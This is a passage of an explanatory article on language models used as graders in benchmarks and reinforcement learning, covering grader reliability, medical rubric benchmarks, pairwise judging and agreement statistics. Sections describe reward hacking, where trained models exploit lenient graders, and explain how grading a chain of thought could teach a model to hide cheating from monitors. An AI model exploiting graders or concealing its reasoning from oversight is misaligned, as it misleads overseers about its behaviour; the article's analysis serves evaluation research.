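# Language models as graders of model answers: uses in training and evaluation, and the risks of graders that are not themselves assessed

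## What a language-model grader is, and the two roles it can have

A language-model grader is a large language model that marks text, most often another language model's answer to a question. Researchers also call it a judge, an autograder, an autorater or a verifier, and call the practice LLM-as-a-judge. The model that wrote the answers is the graded model. In evaluation, the marks are averaged over many questions to produce a benchmark score. In training, they can become the reward, the number that determines which kinds of answer the graded model learns to produce more often. Both uses rely on the marks being right, but Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Judge Reliability Harness* that evaluators rarely measure a grader's reliability systematically or report it next to the benchmark result.

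Language-model graders took over work that older metrics did badly and people did slowly. Metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words and phrases that an answer shares with a reference text. In their survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models*, Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira (2026) note that these counts often correlate weakly with human judgment on complex or creative tasks, and that human marking is costly and hard to scale. Counting shared words works poorly, for example, on a question in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a benchmark of expert-level questions. The reference answer is cos(π/n) / (2(1 + cos(π/n))), and a model's answer is cot(π/n) / (2 cot(π/(2n))). The two expressions look very different, but a half-angle identity turns one into the other. A language-model grader can write out that derivation and mark the answer correct. A mathematician can too, but few teams would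 pay for one to check every answer of every model.

### One grading call from start to finish

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 short factual questions. One asks for the longitude of Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, in decimal format. The reference answer is 33.7738, and anything between 33.7586 and 33.8022 counts as correct, so a model's answer of 33.75 should be marked incorrect.

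The evaluation software now builds a prompt for the grader. *Model Grading*, a manual page for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s evaluation software, Inspect, describes one such prompt, which contains the question, the model's answer, a criterion (here the reference answer with its range) and instructions. The default instructions ask the grader to reason step by step and then give a grade, written as GRADE: C for correct or GRADE: I for incorrect. The software uses a search pattern to extract the last grade in the grader's output, because the graded model might have written "GRADE: C" in its own answer and the grader might repeat that text while reasoning. According to AISI's *Custom Scorers*, the grades are then converted to 1 for correct, 0 for incorrect, 0.5 for partly correct and 0 for no answer, and accuracy is the average of these numbers.

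When the pattern finds no grade, Inspect leaves the answer out of the average instead of counting it as wrong. AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives the example of four answers: one correct, one incorrect, one on which the scoring code failed and one with unreadable grader output. The reported accuracy is 1/2, not 1/4. The rule is sensible, since the graded model was not at fault in the two missing cases. But if a grader tends to fail on long or odd answers, the score underrepresents those answers.

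Grader prompts differ between benchmarks. The one in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), the paper behind OpenAI's original SimpleQA questions, has three labels: correct, incorrect and not attempted. For *Humanity's Last Exam*, the grader (OpenAI's o3-mini) copies out the final answer, explains whether it matches the reference and then outputs yes or no. The prompt includes an instruction not to attempt the problem, probably because a grader that has its own answer may compare the response with that answer instead of the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) studies this failure by deliberately swapping references. In one example, the reference answer for the best goalkeeper of the 2006 football World Cup becomes "Joyce John II", so the grader should mark "Gianluigi Buffon" incorrect.

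Instead of a reference answer, the prompt can contain a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. The grader marks each criterion as met or not met, and these marks can also serve as training rewards. For some behaviour, no correct answer exists. AISI gives the example of sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with the user's mistakes, for which the only criterion is the wording of the prompt.

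The grading described so far is pointwise, meaning that the grader marks one answer alone. In pairwise grading, the prompt contains two answers to the same question and the grader names the better one. A model's score is then its win rate, the share of comparisons that its answers win. Graders tend to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt, a fault known as position bias. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) therefore ran every comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time. If the grader chose a different answer after the swap, the comparison counted as an error, so a grader that always picked the first answer would have scored zero.

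A prompted grader differs from a scalar reward model, which is a language model trained on preference data, usually pairs of answers with a recorded choice between them, to output only a number for each answer. A new criterion generally means retraining the reward model, whereas a prompted grader needs only a new prompt and can write down its reasons. The distinction is not sharp. Tan and colleagues describe language-model judges as a form of generative reward model, and OpenAI's *Graders* documents a single interface, now being phased out, whose scores between 0 and 1 are used for both evaluation and fine-tuning.

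A program that runs tests on code or searches an answer for a pattern doesn't need a language model. Its errors come from its rules. For example, Tan and colleagues found that automatic checkers had rejected some correct solutions because of small differences in formatting.

### The same call in two roles

The answer 33.75 lies just below the permitted range for Lilongwe, so it is wrong. Suppose the grader treats it as close enough and outputs GRADE: C.

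An evaluation team is measuring how many facts a model can recall, and the grader marks the model's answer for the longitude of Lilongwe correct. The team's software records the grade as a 1 and includes it in the average, and nobody looks at the grader's decision again. The team is using the grader as a tool, because it treats the grade as a fact about the answer.

A different team first compares 33.75 with the permitted range and labels it wrong. It then runs the same call with the same prompt and gets the same output. Because the team is evaluating the grader, GRADE: C counts as one mistake by the grader and doesn't add to any model's benchmark score.

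| | Grader as tool | Grader under evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Held fixed | The grader and its marks | The answers and their labels |
| Unknown | How good the answers are | How often the marks match the labels |
| Counts as an error | A wrong answer from the graded model | A mark that differs from the label |

The mistake over Lilongwe is a false credit. The false credit rate is the share of wrong answers that the grader marks as correct, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct answers that it marks as wrong. A single accuracy figure hides the difference between them. Dev and colleagues tested graders on transcripts of AI agents, 16 that broke the marking criteria and 16 that met them. Claude Opus 4.5 overlooked 5 of the 16 violations and wrongly faulted 1 of the 16 good transcripts. Gemini 2.5 Pro overlooked 2 violations and wrongly faulted 4 good transcripts. Both were right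 on 26 of 32, and as tools they would have pushed a score in opposite directions. (With 16 cases on each side, the exact rates are rough.)

A single project can involve graders in both roles. JudgeBench evaluates graders and ranks them the way other benchmarks rank chatbots. Each of its 350 pairs contains one correct and one incorrect answer, labeled using the answer keys and checking programs of existing datasets. In 2024 many strong models did only slightly better than guessing on it. *JudgeProfile* (2026) lists scores as high as 93.5 for Kimi-K3, though no higher than 71.4 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Tan and colleagues also used a grader as a tool when they built JudgeBench. To catch the automatic checkers' formatting errors, they had GPT-4o-mini mark the same solutions and dropped those on which it disagreed with the checker. They then inspected the disagreements by hand, which gave them a small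 assessment of GPT-4o-mini as a grader.

A model can also grade its own answers. If the user names no grader, Inspect uses the model under test by default, unless the user has chosen a setting that raises an error instead. The same network is then both the model being graded and the tool that grades it. Using the model as a grader does not evaluate how well it grades. Self-preference, the tendency of a model to grade answers from its own model family too high, is a particular reason to do that evaluation.

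A grader is harder to classify when it has been checked only against other graders. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) uses GPT-4o-mini as its default grader and supports that choice by comparing three graders on the same answers. On average, pairs of graders agreed 89.4% of the time about whether an answer was accurate, and the paper offers this as evidence of reliability. Two of the three graders came from the Llama 4 family, and the third, GPT-4o-mini, had written the answers.

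Whenever two graders give different marks, at least one is wrong, so average agreement of 89.4% means that the three graders' average error rate is at least half of 10.6%, or 5.3%. Agreement sets no useful upper limit on the error rate, because graders that make the same mistakes agree perfectly. In the table's terms, the second grader's marks are used as labels, though no one has shown that they are right.

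### Same mark again, and right mark

A grader is reliable if it gives the same answer the same mark each time, and valid if its marks are right. The literature uses these terms more loosely. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) counts validity as one component of reliability, while *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) separates a grader's internal consistency from its alignment with human markers.

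A grader can be consistent and still grade badly. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 graders and found that test-retest agreement exceeded 0.95 in large-scale runs, but that high agreement often occurred alongside severe position bias. The two can occur together because a grader that always prefers the answer in first place will give the same verdict every time it receives the same prompt.

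In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measure part of the distinction with two probabilities. S is the probability that the grader's mark stays the same after an edit that leaves the correct mark unchanged, such as a change only to formatting. R is the probability that the grader's mark changes after a small edit that changes the correct mark. A valid grader needs both to be high. A grader that gives every answer the same mark has S = 1 and R = 0. The researchers also prove that neither number constrains the other, so no amount of evidence about S can establish R.

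They measured both for seven graders whose task was to decide whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. Widening a claim about one river basin to all basins, for example, should change the mark. With each grader's threshold set so that S was at least 0.90, S was 0.945 and R was 0.319, so about two thirds of the edits that should have changed the mark did not. Nobody could have guessed this from the steadiness of the marks. Overclaiming is subtle to judge, though, and R would probably be different for a task such as matching longitudes.

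A grader's written reasons are weak evidence too. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) argues that work on such explanations mostly establishes face validity, meaning the marking looks sensible to a reader.

### Who assesses the assessor?

If a grader needs checking and a language model does the checking, then that check needs checking too. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) makes a sweeping version of this regress objection. It argues that answering and grading produce the same kind of judgment, so using one to justify the other is circular, and that neither a better model nor calibrating the evaluator removes the circularity.

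Some researchers have added another layer, called meta-judging, in which a language model receives the question, the answer and a grader's verdict with its reasons, and grades the verdict. Results are mixed. Silva and colleagues report that one framework raised precision on JudgeBench by more than 15%, but they acknowledge that stacked models share similar biases and that meta-judging "mostly checks internal consistency rather than truth". Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, had a model review and correct its own first verdict, and concluded that such second-level judges are largely ineffective.

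The gain on JudgeBench, though, can be seen only because JudgeBench has labels that do not depend on a grader's opinion. The objection therefore goes too far. Calibrating a grader against other models' opinions would be circular, but labels with an independent origin avoid this problem and exist for much of what graders mark.

An answer key is the simplest standard to grade against, but keys contain errors and disputed answers. *Humanity's Last Exam* reports expert audits of samples of 200 questions, and estimates that experts disagree with the key on 15.4% of the public set. Not every disagreement is a mistake in the key, but a grader that matched the key perfectly would still give some wrong marks.

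Planted errors need no key of that kind. A tester rewrites an answer so that it clearly breaks the criteria, and knows the label because they made the error. Dev and colleagues automate this, which reintroduces models into the process. GPT-4o-mini wrote most of the changes, and Gemini 3 Pro checked them before people reviewed the results. The reviewers altered 14 of the 16 agent transcripts with planted violations. Chen and colleagues guard against circularity more strictly. Human annotators decide, with at least 75% agreement, whether an edit changes the correct mark. Chen and colleagues also use three separate model families, one to generate the edits, one to verify them and one to grade them.

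Expert labels can also cover open-ended answers and the work of agents in settings where no test program exists. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) labels agents' runs independently of every evaluator it compares. The labels depend a good deal on how many experts review each item and whether they resolve their disagreements. In the health and biology part of *Humanity's Last Exam*, experts disagreed with the answer key on about 18% of questions after several reviews and a reply from the question's author. The figure would have been 25% if one reviewer's objection had been enough to count a question. The 534 labels that Biskupski and Kleber use to compare 37 models all come from one annotator, so by this standard they are a weak basis for the comparison.

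Other tests need no labels. If swapping two answers reverses the verdict, one of the two verdicts is wrong, whichever answer is better. Repeated grading can also reveal problems. Haas and colleagues had the original SimpleQA grader mark each answer ten times at a high temperature (the setting that controls randomness) and then read the answers on which its marks varied most. One concerned the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon, who, according to the reference answer, could classify 200 stars an hour by 1913. The model had answered three a minute, or 180 an hour, and the prompt's rule about significant figures did not make clear whether to accept that. Haas and colleagues replaced the rule with explicit ranges. Such tests can expose a bad grader, but passing them does not show that a grader is good, because one that marks everything correct passes all the repetition tests.

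The regress therefore stops wherever someone has a label that did not come from a grader. It remains a problem when answers are too difficult for the available experts to judge. Tan and colleagues built JudgeBench partly because crowdsourced markers are unreliable on hard questions, and they expect this problem to grow as models improve.

### What an assessment covers

An assessed grader is one whose error rates someone has measured on answers like those it will mark, using the same prompt and settings. These conditions matter because changing any of them can change the marks. Biskupski and Kleber define a judge as one model combined with one prompt. They tested five prompt designs and found that the best prompt depended heavily on the model.

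A grader's reliability also depends on the marking scale and the kind of answer. Dev and colleagues measured how much four graders' accuracy varied across reliability tests. On yes-or-no safety labels, Claude Sonnet 4.5 varied least, with a standard deviation of 11.13 percentage points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro varied most, with 17.17. On school essays marked from 1 to 6, the order reversed, with 17.18 for Claude and 11.10 for Gemini. These figures are uncertain because the team drew only ten samples from each benchmark, but *Reliability without Validity* reports a similar pattern on a larger scale, with some graders moving by as many as 14 places in the ranking from one benchmark to another.

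Inspect runs a grader with the provider's default settings. According to AISI, these often set the temperature above zero, which makes marks on borderline answers change from run to run. Setting the temperature to zero reduces this variation but does not always remove it.

Assessments also go out of date when providers release new versions of a model. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* therefore treats four successive releases of one model, from MiniMax-M2 to M2.7, as four different graders. Similarly, an assessment taken from earlier work may not apply if the prompt or model has changed. To grade whether a model rightly declined to answer, *Over-Searching* adapts an earlier prompt and cites that prompt's high correlation with human marking. That correlation was measured with a Llama-8B grader, but *Over-Searching* ran its modified prompt on GPT-4o-mini, a combination the earlier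 comparison had not tested.

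## How graders are used in benchmarks and in training

*Humanity's Last Exam*, HealthBench and Arena-Hard all use a language-model grader to produce their scores, and each reports a different kind of check. *Humanity's Last Exam* audited its questions, HealthBench compared the grader's marks with physicians' marks, and Arena-Hard compared its final ranking of models with a ranking from human votes. Only HealthBench's check measures how often the grader is wrong about an individual answer.

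### Matching a short answer to a reference

A model taking *Humanity's Last Exam* writes an explanation, a final answer and its confidence in that answer, from 0% to 100%. The grader, the January 2025 release of o3-mini, then compares the final answer with the reference. For the 24% of questions that are multiple-choice, it mostly has to match letters. The other questions require more judgment. For example, the grader is prompted to accept numerical answers "within a small margin of error", but the prompt doesn't define "small". Haas and colleagues instead wrote explicit ranges into their reference answers.

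The same call also extracts the model's stated confidence, which is used to calculate a second published result, the calibration error. This measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy (a well-calibrated model is right on half of the questions for which it states 50%). If the response contains no confidence figure, the grader's instructions are to enter 100. The eight models in the paper's main results scored between 2.7% and 13.4%, so a response with no stated confidence would nearly always be recorded as a wrong answer given with 100% confidence.

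A grader also influenced which questions got into the benchmark. Contributors had to submit questions that several leading models failed, and GPT-4o graded the models' answers. An exact-match question went forward only if every model failed it. GPT-4o could therefore let through a question that some model could already solve by rejecting a correct answer, or exclude a suitable question by accepting an incorrect one. After more than 70,000 logged attempts, about 13,000 questions reached human reviewers. Models still score slightly above zero on the finished benchmark. The paper attributes this to randomness in their answers, but false rejections during screening would have the same effect.

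The two rounds of expert audits tested the questions and the answer key. The paper gives the grader's exact version and full prompt, but no error rate alongside them. Matching short answers is probably one of the easier grading jobs, so the error rate may be low. It would still be useful to know, because the grader, o3-mini, was also one of the graded models and had the highest score in the table (13.4%, on the text-only questions).

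Errors in the answer key also affect the score. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a corrected version of the dataset, measures how flawed questions bias the reported accuracy and calibration. Two teams using the same grader and prompt can therefore get different scores for the same model if their answer keys differ.

### Marking against a rubric

OpenAI's HealthBench (Arora et al., 2025) uses rubrics to grade models' replies in health conversations, because a good reply to a worried patient can't be matched to a short reference answer. The grader, GPT-4.1, takes the conversation, the reply and a criterion from the rubric, and decides whether the reply meets it.

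Human experts wrote the grading criteria for the 101 open-ended research tasks in *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). One expert drafted a task and its criteria, a second revised them with the first until both were satisfied, and a third did an independent final review. Each criterion has a weight between -5 and 5. Criteria weighted 4 or 5 in either direction are mandatory, and negative weights penalize faults such as false statements or digressions. The benchmark has 2,593 criteria and took over 2,800 hours of human work, or roughly an hour per criterion. Other developers save this time by having a language model write the rubrics, which Sharma and colleagues criticize as circular.

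For HealthBench, physicians also judged whether replies met the criteria, as the grader does. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) reanalyzed these 60,896 labels from 186 physicians in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. The labels cover 29,511 cases, each consisting of one criterion applied to one reply and usually marked by two physicians. GPT-4.1 therefore has both roles in HealthBench, since it scores chatbots and OpenAI evaluates it by comparing its marks with the physicians' labels. The labels cover 34 criteria that recur across conversations, and GPT-4.1 could be more or less accurate on others.

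According to Borgohain and Mariathas, HealthBench reports a macro F1 of 0.709 for GPT-4.1. To calculate this, one first takes the label "met" and counts the cases that both the grader and the physician marked as met (TP), those that only the grader marked as met (FP) and those that only the physician did (FN). Then

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

The same calculation for "not met" gives a second F1, and macro F1 is the plain average of the two. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark that adopted the measure from HealthBench, explains that macro F1 gives both labels equal weight even when one is much more common. In the HealthBench data, about 77% of the labels are "met". A grader that marked everything as met would be right 77% of the time, but its F1 would be 0.87 for "met" and 0 for "not met", for a macro F1 of 0.435. On the same data, a grader that disagreed with the physicians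 on 24% of the criteria under each label would score about 0.71.

Physicians disagreed with each other on 22.5% of the cases, and GPT-4.1 agreed with them about as well as they agreed among themselves. Borgohain and Mariathas call the physicians' disagreement a ceiling on performance.

A grader can agree with individual physicians more often than they agree with each other, so the agreement between physicians isn't quite a ceiling. Suppose that exactly two physicians mark every case and agree on 77.5% of them. On the rest, any mark agrees with one of the two, so an ideal grader could agree with individual physicians about 89% of the time. Data from *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, fit this. Its two physicians agreed with each other at an F1 of 0.756 (calculated as in HealthBench), while the final labels, settled by adjudication, agreed with them at 0.858 and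 0.898. A grader that matches the agreement between physicians is about as good as another physician and can still improve.

The claim that graders match physicians may also depend on the grader and the sample. *JHealthBench-L* tested English-language graders on 52 cases from the public HealthBench labels. The graders scored between 0.667 and 0.674, while physicians compared with one another scored 0.728, but the small sample makes this a weak test.

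Borgohain and Mariathas also found that differences between individual physicians explain only 2.4% of the variation in the labels, and differences between criteria explain 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% comes from the particular case. Physicians mostly agree about clearly good and clearly bad replies and disagree about borderline ones. An average over all cases will probably overstate how reliably the grader can tell two similar models apart, since much of the difference between such models is likely to be in borderline replies. Some of the disagreement seems avoidable, because missing context or ambiguous wording in the conversation more than doubled the odds that physicians would disagree.

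Later medical benchmarks have copied the practice of checking the grader, but their standards vary. In *ClinConsensus*, the chosen grader reached a macro F1 of 0.826 against physicians, compared with 0.759 for a strict GPT-5.1 grader. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) had three senior physicians and a grader mark the same 159 replies, all written by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The grader passed if its macro F1 was at least the lower quartile of the physicians' own values, or if its 95% confidence interval included their average. The second condition is odd because a smaller sample widens the interval and so makes the test easier to pass. *JHealthBench-L* sensibly addresses conflicts of interest by also reporting a model's rank under a second grader when the first grader comes from the same developer as the model.

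A grader can also be assessed carefully, but on answers unlike the ones it is later used to grade. Hughes and Alexander (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Performance on End-to-End Data Science Projects*, wanted to grade data analysis projects written by AI models. Two people marked 40 undergraduate projects in 17 categories and settled their differences by discussion. The researchers used these marks to develop and validate a grader, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the main model, then used it to mark 35 projects by seven AI models, three times each. The validation therefore shows only how well the grader marks student work. Hughes and Alexander observed that the AI models' weaker sections had "the right words" but communicated little, and a grader might be too generous to such writing.

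They were also concerned that a Claude grader might favor Claude Opus 4.6, which came first with 85%. To address this, they repeated the validation with GPT-5.2 as the grader and got consistent results. But the validation set contains only student projects, so a preference for Claude's writing would not have shown up in it. (They add that their broader conclusion would survive even if Claude were only level with its rivals.)

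### Comparing with a baseline answer

In Arena-Hard, a model's score depends on how often the grader prefers its answers to those of a fixed baseline model. The benchmark has 500 user prompts, or 750 in version 2.0, with no answer key or question-specific rubrics. *JudgeArena* (2026), a framework for running such benchmarks reproducibly, lists the original settings. In version 0.1, the baseline answers come from the March 2023 release of GPT-4, and the grader is the November 2023 preview of GPT-4 Turbo. For each prompt, the grader first writes its own answer as a reference. It then compares the two models' answers twice, each time giving a verdict on a five-level scale.

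This is the opposite of the instruction in *Humanity's Last Exam*, where the grader must not attempt the problem. Without an answer key, the grader's own answer is its only reference. If that answer is wrong, the grader may mark down the model that got the question right.

*Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper about a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, describes an early version of the method in its appendix. GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's answers to 350 prompts with those of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the baseline, once with the baseline answer first and once with it second. A win scored 10, a tie 5 and a loss 0, and a significant win or loss counted as three ordinary ones. If a model won significantly in one order and tied in the other, that prompt contributed three 10s and a 5, which average 8.75.

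A grader that always preferred the first answer would give each model one win and one loss per prompt, for a score of 5. Averaging the two orders makes position bias look like a tie, whereas JudgeBench counts it as an error. Averaging protects the ranking from that bias, but it also hides how often swapping the answers changed the grader's verdict.

*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) reports that Arena-Hard's ranking of models has 90.8% agreement with the ranking on Chatbot Arena, which is based on more than a million human preferences, at a cost of $20. It also reports a separability of 87.4%, which is the share of model pairs whose confidence intervals on the benchmark do not overlap. The agreement measure is stricter than rank correlation because it accounts for uncertainty in the rankings. MT-Bench, an older benchmark with 80 conversations, had a rank correlation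 of 89.9% with Chatbot Arena but only 22.6% agreement.

A grader could misjudge many answers and still rank the models correctly if its mistakes affected all of them about equally. Comparing its ranking with one based on human votes would also miss any fault the grader shares with the voters, such as a preference for long, heavily formatted answers. Arena-Hard 2.0 adjusts for length and formatting, so its developers evidently thought style was distorting the results.

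Version 2.0 also changed the baselines to o3-mini for hard prompts and Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing. The software uses GPT-4.1 as the grader by default, but the official leaderboard uses Gemini 2.5, so anyone who compares a default run with the leaderboard is comparing marks from two different graders. The 90.8% figure comes from the 500-prompt version and should not be assumed to hold for either of these graders.

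### Three routes from a mark to a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model on rewards. In mathematics and coding, a program can often compute the reward by checking the final answer or running tests. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that fields like medicine often have no such simple check, because a good answer has to be correct, complete, relevant and safe.

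Developers first turned language models' judgments into rewards through AI preference labels. They had been training scalar reward models on people's choices between answers. In 2022, Anthropic replaced some of these people with a language model in a method called Constitutional AI. The model chose which of two answers better fitted a written principle. Its choices became the labels for harmlessness, while people still provided the labels for helpfulness. Anthropic called this reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF.

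In that design, the grader labels a set of answers before the training run and is not used during it, so a developer can inspect and correct the labels first. But the reward model also learns the grader's mistakes and can extend them to answers the grader never labeled. Later versions of RLAIF dropped the reward model and used the grader's score directly.

A second method is to check answers against a reference. The grader does the same job as o3-mini in *Humanity's Last Exam*, but its yes or no becomes a reward of 1 or 0. A developer might prefer this to a pattern-matching program because such programs reject correct answers in unexpected forms, as some of the checkers behind JudgeBench did. However, a language model can give credit to a wrong answer that no fixed pattern would match.

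In rubric-based reinforcement learning, a formula combines the grader's marks for the separate criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues give it as

reward = (weights of desired criteria met + absolute weights of undesired criteria avoided) / (sum of all absolute weights).

In an invented rubric for a question about sudden chest pain, the answer should tell the user to call an ambulance (weight 5), name other warning symptoms (weight 3), and not recommend a prescription drug (weight -2). The absolute weights add up to 10. An answer that tells the user to call an ambulance, names no symptoms and recommends no drug gets (5 + 0 + 2) / 10 = 0.7. If that answer also includes the sentence "other symptoms can also be serious" and the grader credits this as naming symptoms, the reward becomes 1.0, the same as for a perfect answer.

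Under this formula, a blank answer gets 0.2 because it recommends no drug. In the data that Mahmoud and colleagues used, all the weights are positive, so the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. An answer therefore loses no reward for an irrelevant or false statement unless a criterion requires its absence.

### How small marking differences steer learning

Mahmoud and colleagues train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that uses rewards only to compare answers to the same prompt. The graded model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and each answer gets a reward. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each reward and, in its usual form, divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely.

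Suppose the model writes four answers to the chest pain question that each deserve 0.7. The grader gives three of them 0.7 but gives 1.0 to the one with the vague sentence about symptoms. The average is 0.775 and the standard deviation is about 0.13, so the vague answer gets +1.73 and each of the others gets -0.58. The model learns to write the vague sentence, even though that sentence didn't improve the answer.

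Because of the division, the size of the error makes no difference here. If the grader had given the vague answer 0.73 instead of 1.0, the results would still be +1.73 for that answer and -0.58 for the other three. A minor criterion in a long rubric can therefore have a large effect when the answers are otherwise equal.

However, an error that the grader makes on all four answers cancels out. If every answer gets 1.0, each score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the prompt. This removes any incentive to name the symptoms, but it doesn't teach the model a bad habit. A grader does more harm if its leniency depends on something that varies between answers, such as their length or how confident they sound. A single accuracy figure doesn't show which kind of leniency a grader has.

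Hard questions with a reward of 1 or 0 are particularly vulnerable to grading errors. Suppose a model answers a question eight times and gets it wrong each time. If the grader marks every answer wrong, all rewards are 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. If the grader wrongly credits one answer, that answer gets +2.65 and the others get -0.38, so everything the model learns from the question comes from the grader's mistake.

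Developers have to weigh such errors against cost, because a training run needs a very large number of marks. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several candidate graders before training. They used answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model they were about to train, to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts, and took the majority vote of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as the standard. Three of the candidates show the spread:

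| Grader | Field | Agreement with panel | Wrongly credited | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medical | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Medical | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Medical | 61.9% | 37.1% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Science | 67.5% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

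The paper calls the last two columns false-positive and false-negative rates, but each row adds up to about 100%, so they must be shares of all marks. The false credit rate, as a share of only the criteria that the answer did not meet, is higher than the figure shown. In every row, the grader wrongly gives credit more often than it wrongly denies it, and the imbalance is greatest for the least accurate grader.

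Mahmoud and colleagues use a panel of other models as the standard, which they describe as a stronger reference and not as ground truth. They checked the panel's members against human markers and found macro F1 values between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100. For their training runs, they chose GPT-4o-mini as the weak grader and GPT-OSS-120B as the strong one. According to the paper, weak graders remain a common choice because they are cheap.

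### What a training grader may read

Many models write a chain of thought before they answer. A developer who uses a grader in training has to decide whether to include that text in the grader's prompt. Including it would often help the grader, for example by showing that a model reached the right answer by looking up the test file.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) gives a reason not to show the grader a model's chain of thought. The chain of thought may contain information that training discourages in final answers, such as an intention to misbehave, and an automated monitor can read it and raise an alarm. If the grader also reads it and lowers the reward whenever the model writes that it plans to cheat, the model can gain reward either by no longer cheating or by continuing to cheat without writing about it, which leaves the monitor no text from which to detect the cheating.

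OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, proposes guidelines for the safety documentation developers should have before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under these guidelines, automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. The guidelines also suggest tuning graders to penalize models that exploit their test environments. The first recommendation makes the second harder to carry out, because a grader that cannot read the reasoning has to recognize an exploit from the model's actions and final answer.

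This is worded as a recommendation, and developers can fail to follow it by accident. OpenAI found that graders had scored the chain of thought during some of the training of its recent models. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, examined OpenAI's evidence that this had not damaged monitorability. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it has introduced safety cases and evaluates monitorability during training. That makes it more likely that OpenAI now enforces the separation, but doesn't establish it.

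*OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report from IT之家, describes a recommendation that developers should be able to trace every later use of a model that turns out to be misaligned. The report gives grading as an example. If a developer discovers a problem in a model that has already served as a grader, the models trained on its marks may need attention too.

### Answers shaped by the grader's own marks

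A benchmark grader normally marks answers from models that were not trained on its marks. If o3-mini has a weakness as a grader for *Humanity's Last Exam*, a model may benefit from it by luck, but the model has not been rewarded for exploiting it. In training, the grader's past marks help determine which answers it marks next.

A grader's false credit rate, the share of wrong answers it marks correct, can rise during training even if the grader, its prompt and its settings stay the same. Suppose a grader always credits vague wrong answers and never credits any other wrong answer. At the start of training, 5% of the model's wrong answers are vague, so the false credit rate is 5%. Each false credit makes vague answers more likely. By the time half of the wrong answers are vague, the false credit rate is 50%.

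An assessment from before training therefore describes only the starting point. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their assessment during training. After every 25 training iterations, the panel marked the model's answers to 300 test prompts in each field. With the weak grader, they found that false credits made up a growing share of the newly credited criteria.

Benchmark graders lose their advantage if developers also train against them. A team could train a model using GPT-4.1 to score its answers against medical rubrics, then report a HealthBench score that GPT-4.1 also graded. If the model had learned to exploit a weakness in the grader, exploiting it would raise the benchmark score too. To avoid this, a team needs a test whose grader played no part in the training. Mahmoud and colleagues used HealthBench this way for their own models.

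## Comparisons of graders with human markers

Researchers usually assess a grader by having people mark some of the same answers and counting how often the two marks match. These studies are the main support for the claim that a good grader agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. But the meaning of a figure like 85% agreement depends on how much agreement would arise by chance, which answers the researchers left out, and how well the human markers agreed with each other.

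### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose people have marked 100 answers and found 90 correct. A grader that marks everything correct agrees with them 90% of the time without having caught a single error. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, removes the agreement that two markers would reach by chance:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the share of answers on which the marks match, and p_e is the share that would match by chance if each marker kept the same proportions of marks but assigned them at random. The people mark 90% of the answers correct and the grader marks 100% correct, so p_e = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and kappa is 0. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement.

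Suppose a second grader catches six of the ten wrong answers and wrongly rejects four of the correct ones. It agrees with the people on 92 answers, only two more than before. Like the people, it marks 90% of answers correct, so p_e = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is 0.10 / 0.18 = 0.56. In this example, kappa separates the useful grader from the useless one much more clearly than raw agreement does.

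Kappa depends on the mix of correct and wrong answers as well as on the grader's error rates. A grader that marks 90% of correct answers as correct and 90% of wrong answers as wrong has a kappa of 0.80 when half the answers are correct, but 0.59 when 90% are correct. Kappas from benchmarks with different mixes of answers are therefore hard to compare. Kappa also gives the same weight to accepting a wrong answer as to rejecting a correct one.

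### The 80% figure from MT-Bench

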